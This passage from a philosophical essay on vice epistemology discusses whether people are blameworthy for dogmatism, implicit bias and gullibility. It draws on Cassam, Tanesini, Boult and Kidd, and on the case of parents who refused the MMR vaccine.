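The stronger meaning creates a problem elsewhere in Cassam's account. Zagzebski suggests that a vice is the sort of quality we would mention when describing someone after their death. Cassam thinks this is too strict, because people can be pedantic or long-winded without this defining who they are. But then pedantry can't be reprehensible on the ground that it is part of who a person is. Cassam would have to say either that pedants are always to blame for their pedantry or that we may criticise them on some other ground.

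Dolin's overly humble people, who are reacting against the know-it-alls they grew up with, raise a different problem. Their self-doubt is probably part of who they are, since they value humility and try to live by it. Yet Dolin thinks they deserve guidance rather than criticism. If he is right, why should the young man, whose upbringing was much worse, deserve criticism? A motivational theorist might answer that the overly humble are at least trying to think well. But the young man might be too, if he sincerely wants the truth and believes his teachers have it.

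### Battaly's dilemma

In 2019, Battaly argued that vice epistemology has a "responsibility problem". If vice epistemologists want to criticise people who can't help their vices, they need a notion of responsibility that doesn't depend on voluntary control. It must be broad enough to cover the failings they want to include, such as implicit bias, but narrow enough to exclude poor eyesight.

Tanesini explains how the problem affects Cassam's account. A woman might sincerely believe in racial equality but automatically associate one racial group with violence, which affects how she treats its members. Cassam counts her implicit bias as a vice, which raises the question of whether it reflects badly on her.

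- If it doesn't, she can be blameworthy for the bias without its being reprehensible. But Cassam holds that whatever is blameworthy is also reprehensible.
- If it does, then the kind of thinker she is includes mental habits that contradict her own convictions. It is then hard to see why it shouldn't include short-sightedness as well.

Tanesini recommends that Cassam accept blame without reprehensibility. She says he rules it out only once and gives no detailed argument. He also has reason to allow it, because he counts occasional wishful thinking as a vice. A normally careful person might think wishfully once, out of character, and be entirely to blame. On Tanesini's version, an epistemically harmful feature of someone's psychology is a vice if the person is to blame for it, it reflects badly on them, or both.

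| | Part of the kind of thinker one is? | Can the person change it? | Result on Tanesini's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness from birth | No | No | Not a vice |
| The young man's dogmatism | Yes | Probably not, in Swat | Reprehensible only |
| The egalitarian's implicit bias | No | To some extent | Blameworthy only |
| The columnist's dogmatism | Yes | Yes | Both |

Cassam told Tanesini he prefers to say that implicit bias reflects badly on people, and he denies that impairments such as short-sightedness are part of the kind of thinker one is. She thinks he would need a clearer account of the deep self to defend this. He could instead take implicit bias off the list of vices and criticise people only for failing to correct for it. We treat short-sighted drivers this way, blaming them for leaving their glasses at home and not for their eyesight.

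Tanesini's version gives sensible results, but it makes "vice" look like one name for two different things. She answers this worry with an approach from P. F. Strawson, who studied responsibility by looking at how people actually hold each other responsible, through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Following Shoemaker, she distinguishes three forms of responsibility that go with different attitudes:

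- Attributability: we admire or disdain people for their character, even if they can't change it.
- Answerability: we ask people to justify what they believe or do, and disapprove if their judgement is poor.
- Accountability: we are angry with people who disregard us, and expect them to make amends.

She thinks that people also call someone dogmatic or arrogant for different purposes. One is to hold the person up as an example to avoid, as Aesop does with the cockerel that crows over its victory and is snatched by an eagle. Another is to demand a response, such as an apology or a change of behaviour. Only a demand for change might require that the person be able to change, so the conditions for a fair charge vary with its purpose.

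This fits the mixed feelings people might have about the young man. His aunt could think less of him as a thinker, and be angry with him if he helped close her old school, while accepting that he had little chance of turning out differently. But we can use something as a warning without holding anyone responsible, as a doctor does when showing students an X-ray of a smoker's lungs. And it would be rather unfair to hold the young man up as an example to avoid, since the obvious lesson is to keep children away from the Taliban. Strawson's approach helps explain why we have several notions of responsibility, but to find out which apply to the young man, we have to ask whether his dogmatism is part of who he is and what he could do about it.

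### What is it to blame someone for a belief?

Whether the young man deserves blame also depends on what blame is. Cameron Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame* distinguishes it from negative evaluation. People who blame someone for thinking badly judge that the person has done so, and this judgement also engages them in some way, though philosophers disagree about how.

Many have assumed that blame is an emotion such as resentment or indignation, but that seems too strong for most bad thinking. In one of the survey's examples, Max looks into Prince Harry's love life by reading unreliable tabloids, and his colleague Susan blames him for it. Her criticism may be fair, but it would be strange for her to resent him. Jessica Brown instead explains blame in terms of a desire. On her account, Susan believes that Max has culpably broken a norm of good thinking and wishes that he hadn't, and this belief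 and desire dispose her to reproach him or ask for his reasons. One objection is that people can blame a rival for a foolish mistake and be delighted that he made it.

For Adam Piovarchy, the purpose of blaming people for bad thinking is to teach them to respond to evidence. The practice does this gradually, because people dislike reproach. It might work on the young man after he moves to Lahore, where he might care what his flatmates think of him, but it is less likely to work in Swat, where his teachers would probably praise him for ignoring such reproaches.

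On both Brown's and Piovarchy's accounts, people who blame someone assume that the person is culpable. So neither account gives us a reason to blame the young man if he has a good excuse.

Boult himself develops the milder idea, drawn from Scanlon, that we can blame people just by trusting them less. Members of a community expect each other to think reasonably well, and they intend to trust each other's word unless they have reason not to. We blame someone when we judge that they have fallen short of these expectations and change our attitude to them accordingly. On this account, we might be blaming the young man as soon as we stop taking his word about girls' schools. Any sensible person would stop taking his word about them, whether or not he could help being dogmatic.

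Piovarchy makes a general version of this objection in *Epistemic Blame Isn't Relationship Modification*, arguing that Boult's account eliminates any distinction between blameworthy people and people with an excuse. Suppose two colleagues give you wrong sales figures, one because he didn't bother to check them and the other because someone had tampered with her spreadsheet. You would stop relying on both sets of figures, but you would blame only the one who didn't bother to check. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, contrasts Boult's account with a different explanation of why we trust people less when we learn they have irrational beliefs. Brown asks in *Boult on normative expectations and testimonial injustice* (2025) whether Boult's view would make even victims of oppression blameworthy for their deficient expectations.

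Boult could reply that losing trust in someone counts as blame only if it responds to a failure to meet reasonable expectations. But what we can reasonably expect of someone in Swat depends on his opportunities, so Boult would still need to explain when a lack of opportunity excuses people.

*Epistemic blame* (Boult, 2024) treats the tension behind these disputes as a puzzle. The more a response resembles blame, the less it seems to suit a failure of thinking. Resenting the young man for his dogmatism, for example, would clearly be blame, but he doesn't seem to deserve it. Distrusting what he says about girls' schools is appropriate but hardly seems like blame.

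### Can anyone help what they believe?

A more general reason to doubt that people deserve blame for their beliefs is that nobody can believe something at will. If someone offered you £1,000 to believe that Paris is in Spain, you could say it was, but you couldn't make yourself believe it. So if people deserve blame only for what they control voluntarily, everyone seems to have an excuse for every belief.

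In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy (2005) distinguishes two main kinds of account of moral responsibility, and each suggests a reply. On the first, people are responsible for what they have chosen, directly or indirectly. Although we don't choose to believe a rumour, we choose what to read and whether to check the rumour. Most adults in free countries have a good deal of this indirect control over their beliefs, but the young man has very little.

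On the other kind of account, people are responsible for whatever is properly attributable to them, whether or not they chose it. Angela Smith, whom *The Anatomy of Vice* discusses, thinks that we are responsible for an attitude if our own rational reflection could in principle revise it. This covers a belief about girls' schools but not a headache. Luvisotto (2021) also doesn't require control, and holds that people are open to criticism for a belief if it expresses a vice. On Smith's view, the young man is responsible for his belief even if he will never reconsider it. Luvisotto's view supports criticising him too, but only once we know that his belief expresses a vice, so we can't use it to infer the vice from the belief.

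In *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, the philosopher Elinor Mason thinks we can blame people in the ordinary way if they share our basic moral outlook, but only in a "detached" way if they grew up "without any glimpse of the true morality". If blame for bad thinking works similarly, it matters how complete the young man's indoctrination was. He presumably listens to the engine before he buys a motorbike, and changes his mind if it rattles. So he knows how to follow evidence, but he may never have seen anyone test a religious or political doctrine against it.

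### An ordinary adult

The young man is in a different position from the man who trusts university scientists about cancer but stopped trusting them about the climate when they proposed a tax on his fuel. That man can read whatever he likes, and nobody will hurt him for changing his mind. Suppose his daughter has twice pointed out his inconsistency, and both times he changed the subject. If he is dogmatic about the climate, it is hard to deny that he could do something about it. His daughter can reasonably not only stop trusting him on the subject but also ask him to explain himself, and reproach him if he won't.

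Even when someone has good access to information, we can't infer from their irrational belief that they are to blame for a vice. Suppose we know that a stranger's belief is irrational, and we think there is a 70 per cent chance that it expresses a vice and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance that the stranger could have done something about that vice. The chance that the stranger deserves blame for it is then at most 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), although each step seemed fairly safe. If we know only that the belief is false, and think it 70 per cent likely to be irrational, this maximum falls to about 34 per cent.

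It is often easier to blame someone without attributing a vice to them. If people can be blameworthy for wishful thinking that is out of character, the daughter can blame her father for ignoring the report she sent him without deciding whether he is dogmatic. Noordhof's account of blame for conspiracy theories has the same advantage.

The doctoral thesis *Epistemic blame: its nature and its norms* argues that it is very hard to know whether other people are blameworthy for their beliefs, and that blameworthiness is probably quite rare. It recommends a "charitable reluctance" to blame. This seems right about strangers, because we mostly have to guess what they have read and who has tried to talk to them. The daughter can judge her father much better, since she knows what she sent him and was there when he changed the subject.

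## Parents who refused the MMR vaccine: when the charge of vice is mistaken

Most people who criticise parents for refusing a vaccine have never met them. In *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy* (2021), Cassam argues that such critics are often wrong to call the parents gullible or dogmatic, and that accusing people of epistemic vice can itself be epistemically vicious. In a note citing his article on Oliver and his 2019 book, he admits to "my share of vice-charging" and adds "Mea culpa", though he would like to think that some of his charges were not vicious. He still finds it plausible that vices help to explain the planning of the Iraq war.

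The MMR vaccine protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Britain introduced it in the late 1980s and aimed for 95 per cent uptake to achieve herd immunity, where too few people can catch a disease for it to spread. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a report by Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. They did not claim to have proved one, but Cassam thinks the report would have left readers with a strong impression that it existed. By 2002, uptake had fallen below 85 per cent, and to as low as 71 per cent in some areas. Research published after the report found no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. *The Lancet* retracted the report, the *British Medical Journal* called it fraudulent, and in 2010 the General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register.

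A fall of ten percentage points in vaccine uptake can turn a measles outbreak that would die out into one that grows. Suppose that a child with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune, and that the vaccine always works. At 95 per cent uptake, the child infects 0.75 others on average (15 × 0.05), and the outbreak dies out. At 85 per cent, the average is 2.25, and at 71 per cent it is 4.35, so the outbreak grows. Doctors therefore had good reason to ask why parents were refusing the vaccine.

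### Why critics suspected a vice

In his 2004 book on MMR and autism, Michael Fitzpatrick distinguishes poor and marginalised "passive defaulters" from well-educated, middle-class "active resisters". The resisters were more puzzling, because they tended to follow official advice on diet, exercise and smoking. Lack of education couldn't explain their refusal, so critics looked for some other intellectual failing.

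Fitzpatrick's example of dogmatism is a mother who told a congressional hearing that she and other parents had spent thousands of hours researching autism. She said they knew what had happened to their children, and added, "how dare you think that you will be able to tell us otherwise". Fitzpatrick thinks this outlook can come from selective reading, in which parents get to know one small part of a subject and pick out the information that supports what they already believe.

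Cassam treats such explanations as a version of the "deficit model", on which people hesitate over vaccines because they lack something, such as scientific knowledge. Project EPIC's *The Epistemic Determinants of Health* (2025) similarly criticizes an influential account of vaccine hesitancy by advisers to the World Health Organization. If people lack knowledge, the obvious remedy is to give them more information, but that won't help much if they are drawing on experiences that officials have never asked about. The criticism is a little unfair to the revised version of the advisers' account, which also lists practical barriers and how much information people gather for themselves.

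### How the parents reasoned

Cassam relies mainly on two field studies. The sociologist Jennifer Reich studied American parents who reject vaccines. The anthropologists Melissa Leach and James Fairhead interviewed parents and health professionals, and chatted with parents in the places where they took their babies and small children. To avoid repeating stereotypes, Leach and Fairhead first looked at how parents thought about raising a healthy child in general.

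Many of these parents considered themselves the best experts on their own children, as current parenting advice encourages. They read books and websites and listened to doctors, but often relied in the end on their own sense of what the child needed. When deciding about a vaccine, they asked how likely their child was to encounter the disease, and then how badly it would affect that child. They gave little weight to public health statistics because they saw each child as unique.

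The parents in Reich's study who refused MMR still accepted the tetanus vaccine, because the risks of tetanus seemed much more compelling to them. Their choice had some logic. Measles spreads from person to person, so an unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town will seldom be exposed to it. But tetanus bacteria live in soil and enter through wounds, so other people's vaccinations give no protection against them.

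A mother might believe, to use an invented figure, that either vaccine has a 1 in 2,000 chance of seriously harming her son.

| | Measles | Tetanus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he catches it if unvaccinated | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of serious harm if he does | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Overall risk from the disease | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk she believes the vaccine carries | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
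| Her decision | Refuse | Accept |

Her decisions follow from her estimates, but one of the estimates is badly wrong. If the true risk from MMR were 1 in 100,000, she should accept both vaccines. She may also be overlooking the effect of other people's choices. If enough of her neighbours refuse MMR, her son's chance of catching measles might rise to 1 in 10. The overall risk from measles would then be 1 in 1,000, and she should accept MMR even if it were as dangerous as she believes.

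She is also relying on other families to vaccinate their children. Cassam calls this free-riding an ethical failing rather than an epistemic one. That seems right if she knows what she is doing, but if she hasn't noticed that the protection other families provide could disappear, she has made a mistake in her thinking.

### Gullible, dogmatic or just wrong?

Cassam argues that gullible people trust too easily, whereas these parents distrusted drug companies and official health advice. Many did not believe Wakefield but were confused by conflicting claims and refused the vaccine as a precaution. Those who did believe him showed poor judgement, but Cassam says this need not come from a general flaw such as gullibility, because we would not expect a character trait to be so selective.

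This is hard to reconcile with Cassam's charge that Oliver is gullible, which he made even though Oliver distrusted every official source and might compare mortgages perfectly well. If people can be gullible about some subjects and not others, some of the parents may have been gullible about vaccines. Otherwise, Cassam should withdraw the charge against Oliver. He could point out that the parents studied the official advice, but Oliver has also studied his own subject for years and heard from his critics.

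Distrust can be a fault too. In *Vices of Distrust*, Carter and Meehan (2024) explore epistemic vices that keep people from trusting when they should. A father who dismisses every paediatrician might have one of these vices without being gullible. Cassam grants that the parents may have had other vices, but suspects that they had no more than the average person. This is a guess, since he doesn't compare them with parents who vaccinated their children.

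His defence against the charge of dogmatism relies on Battaly's definition of dogmatists as people who won't seriously consider alternatives to their beliefs. Many of the parents Reich studied had no view about MMR before they had children, so they had nothing to be dogmatic about at that stage. Those who later decided against the vaccine kept studying the official case for it, if only to debunk it, because they were under pressure to justify themselves.

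The part about debunking is weak, because a person can study the other side's case, as a barrister may, with no intention of being persuaded by it. An older study by Anne Rogers and David Pilgrim, which Cassam also cites, offers better evidence. Most of the dissenting parents in it had first accepted vaccines, so they had changed their minds at least once. We would also want to know whether any of them changed back when they saw good evidence.

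Another difficulty is that the fieldwork relies heavily on parents' own accounts of their decisions. People like to think that they make up their own minds, and a mother who picked up her doubts from a friend may sincerely remember having done research. Cassam replies that if we doubt these parents' independence, we should also doubt the independence of parents who vaccinate without asking questions, whom nobody accuses of a vice. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't show that the refusers' accounts were accurate.

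On Cassam's account, parents who believed that MMR causes autism were wrong, but their error didn't show that they were gullible or dogmatic, and many who refused the vaccine didn't hold this belief. He allows that vices may explain some refusals and denies only that we have good reason to think they explain most. A more likely vice is overestimating one's own expertise. Cassam says that parents who do this are thinking viciously, but he wants us to remember that society now expects parents to be experts.

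Cassam also suggests, more radically, that the parents may not have been straightforwardly wrong about the risks, because officials were talking about the average child and the parents were asking about their own. This argument is much less convincing. The average is a poor guide to the risk for a child with a known immune disorder. But if nothing is known to set a child apart, the figures for children in general are the best evidence the parents have. The possibility that the child has an unknown vulnerability to the vaccine doesn't favour refusal either, since the child might just as well be unusually vulnerable to measles.

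### The faults of accusers

Cassam imagines someone who believes that MMR causes autism, and an accuser who concludes that only a gullible person could believe it. He thinks she is at risk of four faults:

- Myopia. She looks for a defect in the man and never asks for his reasons, which might seem better if she knew his other beliefs.
- Oversimplification. She assumes that one cause explains his belief, and that he would agree with her if he were less gullible.
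- Overconfidence. She underestimates how hard it is to find out why other people believe what they do, especially when they disagree with her about fundamental matters.
- Arrogance. She may be using the accusation to express a sense of her own superiority.

She might have some of these faults even if the man really is gullible. In his 2022 talk *Some Vices of Vice Epistemology*, Cassam extended the criticism to his own field and added insensitivity, a kind of inattentiveness to other people's lives, to the list of faults.

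An accusation of vice can also be too generous. Cassam notes that professional propagandists run some anti-vaccine organisations, with budgets in the millions and as many as 60 staff. He thinks their motives are political or financial, so attributing their activities to closed-mindedness misses the point.

All four faults on Cassam's list are epistemic vices, so he might seem to be doing what he criticises. He partly avoids this by speaking of "potential" vices and saying that vice-charging need not involve them. But he also says outright that explaining vaccine hesitancy by gullibility, ignorance and dogmatism is epistemically vicious. By his own standards, he should ask why the critics gave those explanations. Fitzpatrick, for one, had a reason for his view of the mother at the hearing, and he described how selective reading could produce her outlook.

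Cassam's best defence is that his definition covers ways of thinking as well as character traits. We can see that an explanation is oversimplified by comparing it with the facts it leaves out, without knowing anything about the character of the person who gave it. This is a good defence, but critics of the parents can use it equally well. They can say that a mother overestimated her grasp of the science on this occasion without calling her arrogant. Cassam's argument therefore counts mainly against judgements of character, and much less against judgements about particular pieces of thinking.

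### A wrong done to a thinker

Cassam thinks a mistaken accusation can also be an injustice. Miranda Fricker defines an epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower". In one of her examples, the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* disbelieves the truthful testimony of Tom Robinson, a black man, because of racial prejudice.

Unlike Robinson, the parents were mostly deciding what to do, not giving evidence to anyone. Robinson also knew what had happened, whereas nobody can know that MMR causes autism, because it doesn't. Cassam therefore adopts Mikkel Gerken's broader notion, on which someone can be wronged as a thinker without being wronged as a knower. Cassam thinks people who call the parents gullible treat them as passively absorbing misinformation when they are making up their own minds. Leach and Fairhead found little sign of peer pressure either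 way, and Cassam says that, if anything, the pressure was to do one's own research.

This explains what is insulting about being called gullible. It works much less well for dogmatism, because a dogmatist is far from passive. If a mother has weighed the evidence fairly and we call her dogmatic, we still wrong her, but we do so by denying that she listened.

We also need to tell an injustice from an honest mistake. A teacher who finds two identical essays, for example, may reasonably suspect the wrong pupil of copying. Fricker would look for prejudice, but Cassam doubts that the parents faced prejudice against a social type, since they were mostly white, educated and middle-class. Many of them were women, though, and society expects mothers in particular to be the experts on their children. *From vice epistemology to critical character epistemology* notes that Mary Astell wrote in 1694 about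 a culture that expected women to be superficial and submissive. That stereotype may make it easier for critics to believe that mothers are gullible, though we would have to check whether they judge fathers more kindly.

Prejudice is easier to see in accounts of vaccine hesitancy in Africa, which, Leach and Fairhead report, often portray whole populations as "rather unreflective and gullible". Project EPIC describes how global health policy has excluded the people it is meant to serve, partly because officials did not find them credible. It asks policymakers to "give credence to" what communities know about vaccination. That is good advice about a community's experience of past health campaigns, which may well explain its distrust, but it can't extend to false claims about what a vaccine does.

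Cassam recommends *Verstehen*, a German word for understanding people from their own point of view. He raises the worry that this approach might make all views seem equally valid, but he doesn't try to resolve it. The approach is useful in practice because health officials who want to change parents' minds need to know what those parents think.

### What a fair accusation requires

Kidd (2016), in *Charging Others With Epistemic Vice*, argues that a well-founded charge of vice is possible in principle but very difficult in practice. Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic Vices in Public Debate*, shows what such a charge would involve, using the example of the "New Atheists", a group of writers whom critics often call arrogant and dogmatic.

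The critic first has to say what the vice is and how it shows in behaviour, and then document it, which is slow work. Kidd follows Roberts and Wood, who think a charge of dogmatism needs "long and detailed acquaintance" with the person. One bad episode might result from insomnia, illness or stress, and Kidd warns that inferring a vice from a few instances may itself be vicious. By this standard, the mother's outburst at the hearing is very weak evidence of a vice, especially because she was speaking in public about her own child to people she thought had come to lecture her.

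The vice must also be relevant to the dispute. Dogmatic people can be right, so proving that someone is dogmatic does not refute them. But their dogmatism may affect whether we should rely on their word or expect them to learn from criticism. Medical studies count against a link between MMR and autism, and facts about the parents' characters add nothing to that evidence.

Kidd doesn't always find his own standard easy to apply. He writes that the charge of arrogance against the New Atheists is "likely to succeed", because they hold forth on faith and the history of science without consulting the scholars who study them, but he concludes that it is too soon to say whether the charge is true. His caution is sensible, since many of his examples come from one author, Richard Dawkins, and are weak evidence about a group. "Hesitant parents" are a much larger and more varied group. Philosophers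 can fall short of the standard too. *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* (Ingram 2018) uses Kidd's account to argue that a colleague's charge of vice against some moral philosophers is very unlikely to achieve what he needs it to.

Even a careful critic faces two obstacles, one of which Kidd calls the problem of responsibility. People learn to think responsibly from those around them, and he believes that few of us grew up in conditions that teach it well. The young man in Swat is an extreme example, but on Kidd's view most people have a milder version of his excuse. That excuse affects whether we may blame them more than whether they have the vice.

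The other is the problem of consensus. A charge is likely to have an effect only if the accused person shares enough of the accuser's standards, and people tend to make such charges against those who don't. A doctor tells a mother that it is arrogant to trust her own reading over the judgement of paediatricians. She answers that a good mother looks into things for herself. They agree about what she did, but she is proud of it. The doctor's charge may still be true even if it has no effect on her. Lavorerio (2023), in *Cognitive Peerhood, Epistemic Disdain, and Affective Polarisation*, adds a reason to expect this problem, since deep disagreements may make it hard not to regard one's opponents as cognitively flawed.

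### Societies that produce vices

Kidd has since proposed a change of direction, which he calls critical character epistemology. It studies how social conditions produce vices, especially under oppression, with the aim of changing those conditions. *From vice epistemology to critical character epistemology* builds the approach on two ideas. A person's "epistemic predicament" is the dangers and difficulties they face as a thinker because of their place in society. "Epistemic corruption" is damage to their intellectual character from conditions that encourage vices.

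Corruption can give someone a new vice, activate a dormant one, or make an existing one stronger, more stable or wider in scope. Kidd lists several conditions that might do this. A society might give authority to people who think badly, or penalize good thinking, as when people who speak up risk violence. It might also present a vice as a virtue, so that people don't notice what is happening to them.

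That last condition fits the parents rather well. Books and magazines tell a mother that nobody knows her child as she does and to trust her instincts. This is good advice for judging whether her child is tired. If she applies it to immunology, she is overconfident, but she will probably think she is being responsible. Kidd also suggests that privileged people may be more prone to arrogance and similar vices, which might help explain why prosperous, well-educated parents so readily overruled their doctors. These are hypotheses, and Kidd says testing such ideas will take empirical research. Still, asking what encouraged the parents' overconfidence is better than asking whether they were gullible, because the answer might tell us what to change.

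This approach still explains people's beliefs partly by their vices. *Socializing Responsibility* goes further, arguing that people can "believe virtuously but falsely" because of how signs of reliability are distributed in society, and that institutions may then be responsible for the false beliefs. A medical journal that publishes a bad study is a plausible example of such an institution.

Some philosophers worry that this excuses too much. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* considers ancient slaveholders and 1950s sexists, whose moral ignorance was common in their societies. It argues that such ignorance often results from the exercise of vice, and that people can then be blameworthy for acting on it even if many others share it. Moral ignorance may differ from ignorance about vaccines, but if the argument carries over, parents can't escape criticism merely by showing that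 the other parents they knew believed the same thing.

Cassam objects to calling the parents gullible because it treats them as passive. Explaining their beliefs entirely by parenting culture and bad journalism risks condescension too, since it also treats them as passive and implies that they could not have done better. If they were making up their own minds, we can ask them to defend what they decided.

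A doctor could tell the mother who accepted the tetanus vaccine but refused MMR that she has greatly overestimated the danger of MMR, and that measles becomes more likely each time a neighbour makes the same choice. He would be criticising her reasoning and assuming that she can improve it, but he wouldn't have to decide whether she has a vice.
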